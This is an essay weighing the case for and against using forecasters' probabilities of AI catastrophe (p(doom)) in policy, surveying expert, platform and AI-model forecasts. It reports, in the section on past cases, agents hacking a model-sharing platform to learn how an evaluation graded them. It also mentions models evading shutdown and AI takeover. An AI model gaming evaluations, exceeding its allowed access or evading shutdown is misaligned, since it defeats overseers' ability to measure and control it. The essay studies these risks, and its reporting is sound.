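# Using Forecasters' Probabilities of AI Catastrophe to Guide Decisions: The Case For and the Objections

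## What the forecasts are and where the numbers stand

A forecast of AI catastrophe gives the probability, as a percentage, that artificial intelligence will kill a large part or all of humanity. AI researchers offer these figures in interviews and on social media, websites collect them from volunteers, and research institutes survey panels of experts. Since September 2026, one institute has also published forecasts from AI models. People who work on AI call such a number a p(doom), short for "probability of doom", a term few others had heard until recently.

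On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), backed him and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In the full statement, which appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The radio station Gaydio reported that he thought the risk from present models was low.

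Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios explained the alarm by saying that 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while almost nobody outside would board a plane at those odds. Darren Jones, formerly chief secretary to Keir Starmer in the British government, cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. Others objected to the number itself. Gold (2026) argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that stating a probability implies expertise, and that no field has a track record of predicting an AI-caused extinction. Shendruk (2026) complained in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the 10% sounds scientific and so lends authority to an otherwise wild claim.

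Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, asked Coxon what people are supposed to do about this risk. The economist and columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked what such forecasts are for. He observed that people make predictions as small talk, to get attention and to build a reputation, and only sometimes to inform a decision. A government or private person with a decision to make needs to know whether these numbers can help them make it.

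### What a probability of this kind means

Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects an event, given what that person knows. It cannot be a frequency, because nobody has observed many civilisations building superintelligence and counted how many survived. Someone whose probability for an event is 10% would be indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens and a ticket that pays $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn where 10 of the 100 balls are red.

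A single probability other than 0 or 1 can't be proved right or wrong by what happens, but a long run of them can be checked against outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if her probabilities match how often things happen. For example, of 200 events to which she gave a 10% chance, about 20 should occur. Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative. In a town where it rains on a fifth of days, a forecaster who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

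Scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and closer to zero is better. The same forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not.

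Both rules are "proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. Suppose she believes 10% and states some number *q*. Her expected Brier score is 0.1(1 − *q*)² + 0.9*q*², which reaches its minimum of 0.09 at *q* = 0.1. Rounding down to zero would give her 0.10, and exaggerating to 50% would give her 0.25. The two rules differ most near zero, where many forecasts of catastrophe lie. If an unlikely event happens, the Brier scores of a forecaster who gave it 0.1% (0.998) and one who gave it 1% (0.980) are almost the same. The logarithmic score gives them −6.9 and −4.6, and its penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite.

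A scoring rule needs an outcome to score against. Harford recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who did much to make forecasting a field of research, dealt with vague experts by tying their forecasts to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Forecasters call the settling of a question its resolution. Harford notes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the question is human extinction.

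### Who produces the numbers

The best-known figures come from individuals. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the probability of doom at 99.99%, and Elon Musk has put it at around 20%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, said only that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said 10% to 20%, but added in the same interview that anyone who estimates such things is "really just making a wild guess".

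Two more estimates appeared that autumn. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that superintelligent AI kills all humans at roughly 50%. He did not claim the figure was precise, and the summary of his TIME essay in *Media Monitor* (2026) gives no time frame for it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% within one year and near 50% within three if the labs fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). Nobody combines statements like these or scores them for accuracy.

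Forecasting platforms require a written question and a closing date. On Metaculus, anyone with an account can enter a probability and revise it later. The site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and it scores forecasters with a variant of the logarithmic score once a question resolves. For jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), Metaculus showed 1% in January 2025, with a band from 0.1% to 8% around it. The figure was also 1% around October 2025, by which time the question had attracted about 1,800 forecasters. It resolves on 2 January 2100.

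Manifold is a market where users buy and sell "yes" and "no" shares with play money. The price serves as the probability, and a trader's score is their profit or loss. A market's written criteria can have odd consequences. In the comments on a Manifold market about extinction before 2030, one trader pointed out that uploading every human mind to a computer would count as extinction, because the criteria specify biological humans.

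On a panel, unlike a platform, the organisers choose who answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy answer a new set of questions each month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The Institute also questions members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. It reports the median of each group, so a few extreme answers barely move the result. Some LEAP questions, such as AI's share of US electricity use in 2030, will resolve soon enough to score, but those about catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 will not.

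In its ninth survey wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a global catastrophe. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines this as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The 10% threshold comes from the Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which involved 169 forecasters. Small differences in wording matter a lot in such surveys. The Institute had to revise an early LEAP report after critics noticed that it had treated answers to a question about how people would later judge an outcome as probabilities of the outcome itself.

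The Institute's newest figures come from AI models rather than human forecasters. They are produced by the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the Institute launched on 11 September 2026, three days after Hubinger's post. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with one model per family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic, two companies whose own products are part of what is being forecast.

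In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its key sources. The Institute repeats the exercise weekly and takes the unweighted median of the four answers, which is the average of the middle two. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, the answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. Since the middle two average about 6% and neither exceeds 7.5%, neither can be much below 4.5%. Three models therefore roughly agree, and Opus 5 is far below them. A plain average of all four would have been about 5.25%.

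Nobody can score AIRO's long-range answers yet. The Institute takes them seriously because the models have been accurate on ForecastBench, which Epoch AI describes as a running test on events whose outcomes are not yet known. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) lists how far such accuracy carries over to less ordinary questions as an open problem. AIRO also covers smaller harms, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages. Harford considers this a real advantage because people can observe smaller losses, which may provide some information about the larger ones.

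### The figures

The LEAP figures below are experts' medians. The AIRO figures date from 10 September 2026. Both sets come from the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post, except the 62% in the last row, which comes from the institute's report on the ninth wave. The Metaculus figures on extinction after AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most cognitive work) and on a population below 5,000 appear with will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024).

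| Outcome | Deadline | Probability | Group | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% | Evan Hubinger | Sept 2026 |
| Superintelligent AI kills all humans | None given | About 50% | Geoffrey Irving | Oct 2026 |
| AI takeover, if labs do not take proactive steps | Within three years | Near 50% | Paul Christiano | Nov 2026 |
| Human extinction, any cause | 2100 | 1% | Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | About Oct 2025 |
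| Humans extinct five years after AGI | Five years after AGI | 2% | Metaculus, 142 forecasters | About Oct 2025 |
| AI cuts humanity to under 5,000 people | 2100 | 2% | Metaculus, 76 forecasters | About Oct 2025 |
| Population falls by 10% or more within five years, any cause | 2100 | 33% | Metaculus, 413 forecasters | About Oct 2025 |
| AI-caused catastrophe, over 10% of humanity dead | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 |
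| Catastrophe of that size, any cause | 2050 / 2100 | 4.2% / 10% | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 |
| AI-caused catastrophe, at least 10% of humanity dead | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% | AIRO, four AI models | Sept 2026 |
| Catastrophe of that size, any cause | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1.1% / 8.5% / 19% | AIRO, four AI models | Sept 2026 |
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages | 2050 | 62% | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 |

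### Why the rows do not line up

The figures in the probability column, which run from 0.3% to 62%, are for different events, so they are not a range of estimates of AI doom. LEAP's experts gave 62% to an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, which is consistent with the 2% they gave to one that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year.

Extinction is a still narrower outcome, and older Metaculus forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much less likely it is. Around October 2024, Metaculus showed a 30% chance of the population falling by at least 10% by 2100, and a 37% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. In August 2025, it showed a 22% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would cut the population by 95% or more. Multiplying the first two figures gives about 11% for an AI catastrophe, and multiplying all three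 gives about 2.4% for near-extinction through AI. Neither product deserves much weight, because different people answered each question at different times, but raising the threshold from a tenth of humanity to nearly everyone cuts the estimate by more than three quarters.

Loss of control, Christiano's subject, does not fit on this scale. Humans could lose control of the world to AI systems and mostly stay alive, and an engineered pandemic could kill a billion people with governments still in charge. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that p(doom) typically refers to extinction within this century, whereas existential risk also includes futures where people survive but are permanently stuck in a drastically worse state. Scribner points out that some people who quote a p(doom) mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control. The AIRO models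 are asked about human disempowerment separately.

The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies between surveys. In a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. The University of Queensland's announcement (2026) defines such outcomes as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The results sound far gloomier than LEAP's partly because LEAP's threshold is roughly 800 times as many deaths. Scribner included a chart of the survey results in an explainer on how AI could kill everyone.

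Different deadlines distort comparisons just as much. If the risk were the same every year, 10% within a decade would mean about 1% a year, and about 54% by 2100. But few forecasters expect a constant risk. Treated as a single path, AIRO's medians imply a risk of about 0.11% a year until the end of 2030, 0.29% a year from then to 2050, and 0.14% a year for the rest of the century. (This is approximate, since the middle models may differ from date to date.) On that path, the models' figure for autumn 2036, Hubinger's deadline, would be about 2%. His figure is at least five times as high, even though it covers only the death of everyone, while theirs includes any AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

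Some rows also carry a condition, and quoting the number without it changes what the number means. Christiano's 50% assumes that the labs do not act, and one of the Metaculus questions covers a period that begins only when AGI arrives. LEAP and AIRO also publish forecasts that are conditional on how fast AI advances.

Even careful writers often drop definitions and dates when they repeat the numbers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In the AIRO launch post, this became a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030. Harford, writing within about two weeks of AIRO's launch, put its figure for 2050 at under 5%, compared with 6% in the launch post. A weekly rerun may explain the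 difference, although his figure for a catastrophe from any cause, 8.5%, is unchanged from the launch.

The forecasts from LEAP's experts and the AIRO models cover nearly the same question for the same dates. The models' figure is about one and a half times the experts' for 2030, three times for 2050 and two and a half times for 2100. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100, the forecasts are 10% from the experts, 19% from the models and 33% from the Metaculus forecasters. Wording can explain little of that spread, most of which is disagreement about how dangerous the century will be.

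## The case for using the numbers

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Hickman (2024) replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that putting probabilities on even unprecedented events helps people say what they expect, reason without close precedents and stake their reputations on their views. Molly Hickman was then a technical product manager at Metaculus and had previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute.

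### Decisions already rest on a probability

A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe is acting as if the risk is too small to be worth the money, even if no official has written down a probability. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) points out that anyone who tries to influence the future is placing "bets" on it, with or without a forecast, though he has some sympathy with people who distrust all predictions about the distant future.

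Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, noticed such unstated bets in congressional hearings on AI. Speakers assumed the risk was big enough to matter for policy, but hardly anyone said how big they thought it was. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he explained that the Institute publishes its panels' numbers to give such debates a starting point. The experts and superforecasters might all be wrong, he said, but a reader can at least say "I am much less concerned than the people in this report" and explain what the panels missed.

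James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, used to doubt that estimating the chance of nuclear war was worthwhile, but the war in Ukraine changed his mind. Fear of escalation was shaping American policy, so officials must have had some view of how likely escalation was, and Acton thought it better to state that view and test it. An official who said only that the risk was "real but small" could mean a 0.01% or a 10% chance that Russia would respond to an attack on Crimea with nuclear weapons. Acton wrote that giving Ukraine the equipment for the attack is quite rational if the chance is 0.01%, but much harder to support if it is 10%.

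American officials have sometimes put figures on nuclear risk. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites a report by the journalist Bob Woodward that US intelligence put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at 50% if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said the United States had been reluctant to supply long-range weapons partly because the risk might rise "from 5 to 15 per cent".

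A decision doesn't reveal a precise probability, though. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara deliberately gave up "probability logic" for "possibility logic". He argued that you would not order airstrikes on the Soviet missiles if even one bomb might get through and destroy an American city. Any probability above some low threshold would have led him to the same choice. Similarly, someone who supports a cheap AI safety measure need not have decided whether the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 10%. The argument from unstated bets is a good reason to ask officials what probability they are assuming, but they may truthfully answer with a wide range.

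### What words leave open

People who avoid numbers usually use words such as "unlikely" instead. Richards Heuer's *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* (1999) describes an experiment in which 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports saw sentences that differed only in their expression of probability. The officers said what percentage they took each expression to mean. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but differed widely about the others. "Possible" is especially ambiguous, since people use it for probabilities from 17% to 89%, according to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025).

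Colleagues can misunderstand each other without noticing. One intelligence analyst wrote that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week" and later said he had meant a chance of about 30%. The analyst who had helped him prepare the article thought the chance was about 80%. Heuer argued for months with a colleague about whether a source was probably genuine or probably under hostile control. When they put numbers on it, each said "at least 51%" for his own side, and the argument ended.

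Heuer worried most that readers interpret a vague word to fit what they already believe. An ambassador who reads that there is "little chance" of an attack on the embassy may take this to mean one in a hundred and do very little, or one in four and do a lot. Hickman makes the same complaint about the AI debate, where Narayanan and Kapoor called a risk "negligible" without saying what that meant.

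Replacing probabilities with vague words also loses information that good forecasters have. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into categories like those that intelligence analysts use, and the forecasts became consistently less accurate. Suppose a forecaster rightly gives many events a 1% chance, but an editor describes them all as "very unlikely", which readers take as 5%. The average Brier score worsens from 0.0099 to 0.0115. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

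This is good evidence against the common complaint that numbers in politics are just false precision. But the study could measure accuracy only because its questions had resolved. It shows that rounding makes skilled forecasters' predictions less accurate, and nobody has shown that forecasters have any skill at predicting human extinction.

Numbers can mislead readers too. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that people uncomfortable with numbers often misinterpret probabilities, and that even doctors struggle with risk estimates. Hubinger's 10% may have alarmed outsiders for a similar reason. Readers can learn from a number how likely the speaker thinks the event is, but not how much evidence supports that opinion.

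Carlsmith is unusually open about this. He estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and warned readers to hold the figure "very lightly". He gave it anyway because he thought it conveyed his best guess better than "significant risk" would, and because it would make disagreement more productive. He reached it by multiplying his probabilities for six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

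| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and understand power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
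| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 5.1%. A critic who accepts every estimate except the third, and puts that one at 80%, gets just over 10%. Both sides then know that they disagree about how hard it is to build safe systems, and can argue about that.

### Checking whether beliefs fit together

Hickman uses an imaginary disagreement to show how much people can convey with numbers. One person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and another puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

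The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, which Hickman does not mention. A person's overall probability of catastrophe has to equal the sum of two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(attack) × P(catastrophe if attack) + P(no attack) × P(catastrophe if no attack)

For the sceptic, the first part alone is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. The second part can't be negative, so the sceptic's real probability must be at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. To keep the stated one in a million, the sceptic would have to give the attack at most a 0.1% chance, or raise their probability to no more than one in 10,000 after it.

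The worried person passes the same test. The case where the attack happens contributes 0.8 × 0.102 = 8.16% to the 10% total, which leaves 1.84% for the case where it doesn't. Dividing that by the 20% chance of no attack gives 9.2%, so this person should become slightly less worried if the attack never comes.

The inconsistency in the sceptic's position is visible only when the position is stated in numbers. In words, it sounds sensible to say that catastrophe is extremely unlikely, that an attack is very unlikely, and that an attack would be a serious warning. With the numbers, readers can also catch a mistake by Hickman, who calls the sceptic's move from one in a million to one in a thousand a "10x update" when it is a thousandfold increase.

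Some real sceptics pass. In a study that Karger describes, a group that put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1% was asked about an independent evaluator finding, by 2030, that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The group gave this about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their figure to 1%. The product is 0.01%, comfortably below 0.1%. (These are figures for a group, so the check is rough.)

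However, people can pass this consistency test and still disagree widely. A sceptic who moves to one in 100,000 can pass, and so does the worried person at 10%, though their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. The test can reveal a mistake in someone's reasoning but not which of two consistent people is closer to the truth.

### What a change in the number can tell us

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a forecasting tournament on existential risk might give different numbers if someone repeated it. Hickman thinks forecasts should change like this as news comes in. Her example is a Metaculus question, opened on 11 December 2021, on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. In the table, the forecasts for 15 December, 28 January and 11 February come from Hickman, and the others from Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022).

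| Date | Metaculus forecast | What politicians and the press were saying |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | 35% | |
| 15 December | 34% | *Foreign Policy*: Moscow "probably won't move on Ukraine" |
| 18 January 2022 | 52% | |
| 28 January | 45% | President Biden: a "distinct possibility" |
| 9 February | | Al Jazeera: "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine" |
| 11 February | 70% | |
| 12 February | 65% | |
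| 19 February | 75% | |
| 22 February | 89% | |

Russia invaded on 24 February. As Hickman says, someone who read only the headlines would have had no obvious way to combine them. The forecast gave a single figure that anyone could follow. Its rise from 34% to 70% in two months multiplied the forecast odds of an invasion by about four and a half, which is a strong signal.

The forecast was more useful as a warning than as an estimate. Metaculus later described the rise as steady, but the figure fell by seven points in late January. Over the life of the question, the crowd earned a baseline score of −6.1, according to Metaculus' *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021). Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that someone who answered 50% every day would score 0, so the crowd did slightly worse than that. It still beat its average member. One question is weak evidence of a platform's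 accuracy, and Hickman chose a case in which the number rose and the event then happened. A fair test of the forecasts as warnings would also count false alarms.

Karger wants to track beliefs about existential risk the way economists track beliefs about inflation. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has regularly collected forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. A similar series on AI would show whether experts were becoming more worried, and which policies they expected to help. But economists can learn how far to trust their survey by checking it against monthly inflation figures, and forecasts of extinction can't be checked that way. A rise in the forecast risk of extinction might reflect new evidence or a change of mood. Carlsmith says that his central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. A year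 after publication, he made a lasting revision from 5% to over 10%, which is hardly bigger than those swings.

### Comparing risks that have no track record

Governments have to divide money and attention among dangers for which they have very different kinds of evidence. For asteroids, astronomers can start from how often large ones have hit the Earth. AI takeover and nuclear war between great powers have no agreed reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Acton compares forecasting nuclear use to forecasting a modern presidential election using only the results before 1804. A probability at least puts all these dangers on one scale. Hickman goes further, arguing that a solid case for a very unlikely disaster is less useful for decisions than a rich set of speculative cases about a larger risk.

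That depends on whether the speculative numbers are good enough to rank the risks. Acton and his colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment tried to find out which nuclear crises were the most dangerous. In three workshops in 2024, 36 experts and skilled forecasters estimated how crises with North Korea, Russia and China might escalate, but their estimates were too far apart to tell. For one scenario involving China, the highest and lowest probabilities of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

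The numbers failed to rank the dangers, but the exercise was still useful for other reasons. Participants had stressed in discussion their uncertainty about how a war might escalate. But their numbers implied, on average, a 70% to 75% chance that an all-out war would follow one particular path out of sixteen, and they disagreed on which path. They did agree about early nuclear alerts. Their figures implied a 40% to 45% chance that an adversary that put its nuclear forces on alert would do so before the crisis had killed another 100 people. This led Carnegie to conclude that preventing early alerts was a promising and somewhat neglected way to reduce the risk.

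### Answering for a forecast

Biden's "distinct possibility" would have been defensible whether or not Russia invaded, whereas a forecast of 45% can be scored against what happened. Hickman wants to hold people in the AI debate to account in this way. She argues that if someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI advances, others should be slower to believe their claims that AI is all hype. The same would apply to someone who keeps predicting disasters that do not happen.

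Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 numerical judgments by some 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, but two minutes of training made them significantly better. Friedman could measure the overconfidence and the improvement only because the judgments were numerical. Expressing their judgments clearly did not make the officials accurate, however. Anyone who gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 may be just as overconfident, and scoring that forecast would come too late to help.

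Forecasters can be held accountable for their predictions about cyberattacks, new AI abilities and smaller disasters, and Hickman thinks these predictions matter more to governments. She concedes that much of the value of forecasting existential risk comes from identifying the precursors of a catastrophe, and that the exact distribution of p(doom) estimates matters less. In her view, policymakers should ask how much risk they will accept and what is most likely to avert disaster. In a comment under her essay, she added that single probabilities do not express people's models of the world very well.

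Others who favour forecasting have similar reservations. Karger says there is less evidence so far that subjective forecasts of this kind are useful, and that officials find it hard to rely on a "black box number" without the reasoning behind it. Acton recommends forecasts for specific scenarios, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, but doubts the value of estimating the chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO in the next 50 years. Most headline figures for AI catastrophe are much more like the NATO forecast than the Crimea one.

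## The case that they are too unreliable for public policy

Geoffrey Hinton has said that if he were advising governments, he would tell them there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, quote him in support of a rapid policy response. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not act on such advice. They accept that a 10% risk over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society, but they don't think anyone has grounds for the 10%. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence, and they want officials to do the same with forecasts of AI catastrophe.

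Their objection covers only public policy. They don't mind researchers forecasting extinction, and they allow that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to someone wondering whether to change career because of AI. They also largely agree that people can put probabilities on one-off events. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, but they hold officials responsible for their use of the numbers.

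Narayanan and Kapoor welcome forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, changes in the job market or military spending on AI. A forecaster who has predicted several milestones well has shown a relevant skill. But the wording of a question can make a milestone forecast of little use for policy. In 2024, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with that estimate but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science.

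### Counting past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right: induction, deduction and judgement. Induction means reasoning from past observations, as when an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The estimate might shift by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts as similar, but insurers can tolerate that. Forecasters have tried comparing AI extinction with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

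Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is a difference of degree. A Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015, but Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. They accept that forecasters have shown skill at geopolitical questions like this, so their argument depends on human extinction from AI being much further from any precedent.

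The claim that forecasters have no relevant past cases to count was easier to maintain in 2024 than it is now. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses this and several similar cases. Forecasters can now count small losses of control, but they would still need a way to use them to estimate the chance of a very large one.

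The shortage of precedents is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's own predictions. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for the inequality and upheaval they expect from AI. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that they jump from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with past technologies. If the Industrial Revolution is too unlike superintelligence to support a high estimate of the risk, it can't support a low one either.

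### Calculating from a theory

A forecaster with a good enough theory can work out a probability by deduction, without any past cases. Someone who has never seen a game of poker can calculate that the chance of being dealt two aces is 4/52 × 3/51, or 1 in 221.

Asteroid forecasts combine deduction with induction. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as their energy rises. They extend that pattern to impacts larger than any they have seen. Suppose, with invented figures, that asteroids of a certain energy hit the Earth once a year, and that each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts eight times rarer. An impact with a million times the energy is six such steps up, so it would happen about once every 8⁶ (roughly 262,000) years, a risk of about 0.04% per century.

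The scientists also need to know how large an impact would be catastrophic. They use data from nuclear weapons tests and some assumptions from physics to calculate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. This lets them estimate the probability of a disaster nobody has ever observed.

Nobody has a comparable rule for how much rarer AI accidents become as they get ten times worse. Such a rule would be hard to find because people, unlike asteroids, change their behaviour after a small accident. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it is roughly as much as the human brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much shakier than those about asteroids, and the estimates don't address loss of control. Carlsmith derived his 5% from the probabilities of six steps, but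 each of those probabilities was his own judgement.

A reader commenting on the 2024 essay also objected that it is often unclear how much safety work a p(doom) takes for granted. An asteroid forecast can leave out human action, which gives officials a baseline for judging whether a plan to deflect asteroids is worthwhile. AI poses no risk without human action, and that action already includes companies' work on making their systems controllable, which customers want. Forecasters can partly fix this problem by stating their assumptions, as Christiano did.

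Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong. A careful forecaster has to allow for that possibility, so even a forecaster with a model ends up guessing. But the same argument applies to estimates of asteroid risk. Asteroid forecasters have thousands of observations that limit how wrong their estimates can be, and AI forecasters have nothing similar, but both have to use some judgement.

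### Relying on judgement

Most forecasts of AI extinction rest on judgement alone. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a judgement, like any other estimate, needs a basis in past cases or theory, and that calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining it.

Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the forecasters' written reasons were the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run better. Another was that AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

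However, people can have good judgement without being able to explain it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics, where a forecaster's record can justify trusting her, but they doubt that such a record justifies trusting her forecasts of extinction. If someone who had called many elections correctly announced that aliens were about to land, we would not believe her. They also argue that no realistic track record could reveal that a forecaster greatly overestimates very rare events, and they suspect that forecasts of AI extinction are biased upwards. If they are right about track records, an official can't decide which forecaster to believe on the basis of judgement alone.

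The Knight Institute paper adds that a catastrophe from misaligned AI is a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might tell us whether it is. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements showed that it would almost certainly miss. The paper doesn't count nuclear war as speculative, because its probability mostly reflects how unpredictable events are.

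This is a good reason to pay for research, but a weak reason to ignore the risk until the research is done. Suppose an official thinks the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 10%. If she has to decide before anyone finds out which, she faces a 5% risk.

### Reasons people could accept

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people owes them an explanation, unlike someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby. They hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their main example is a ban on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The people and companies who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a speculative future danger, and a bare probability gives them no argument to examine.

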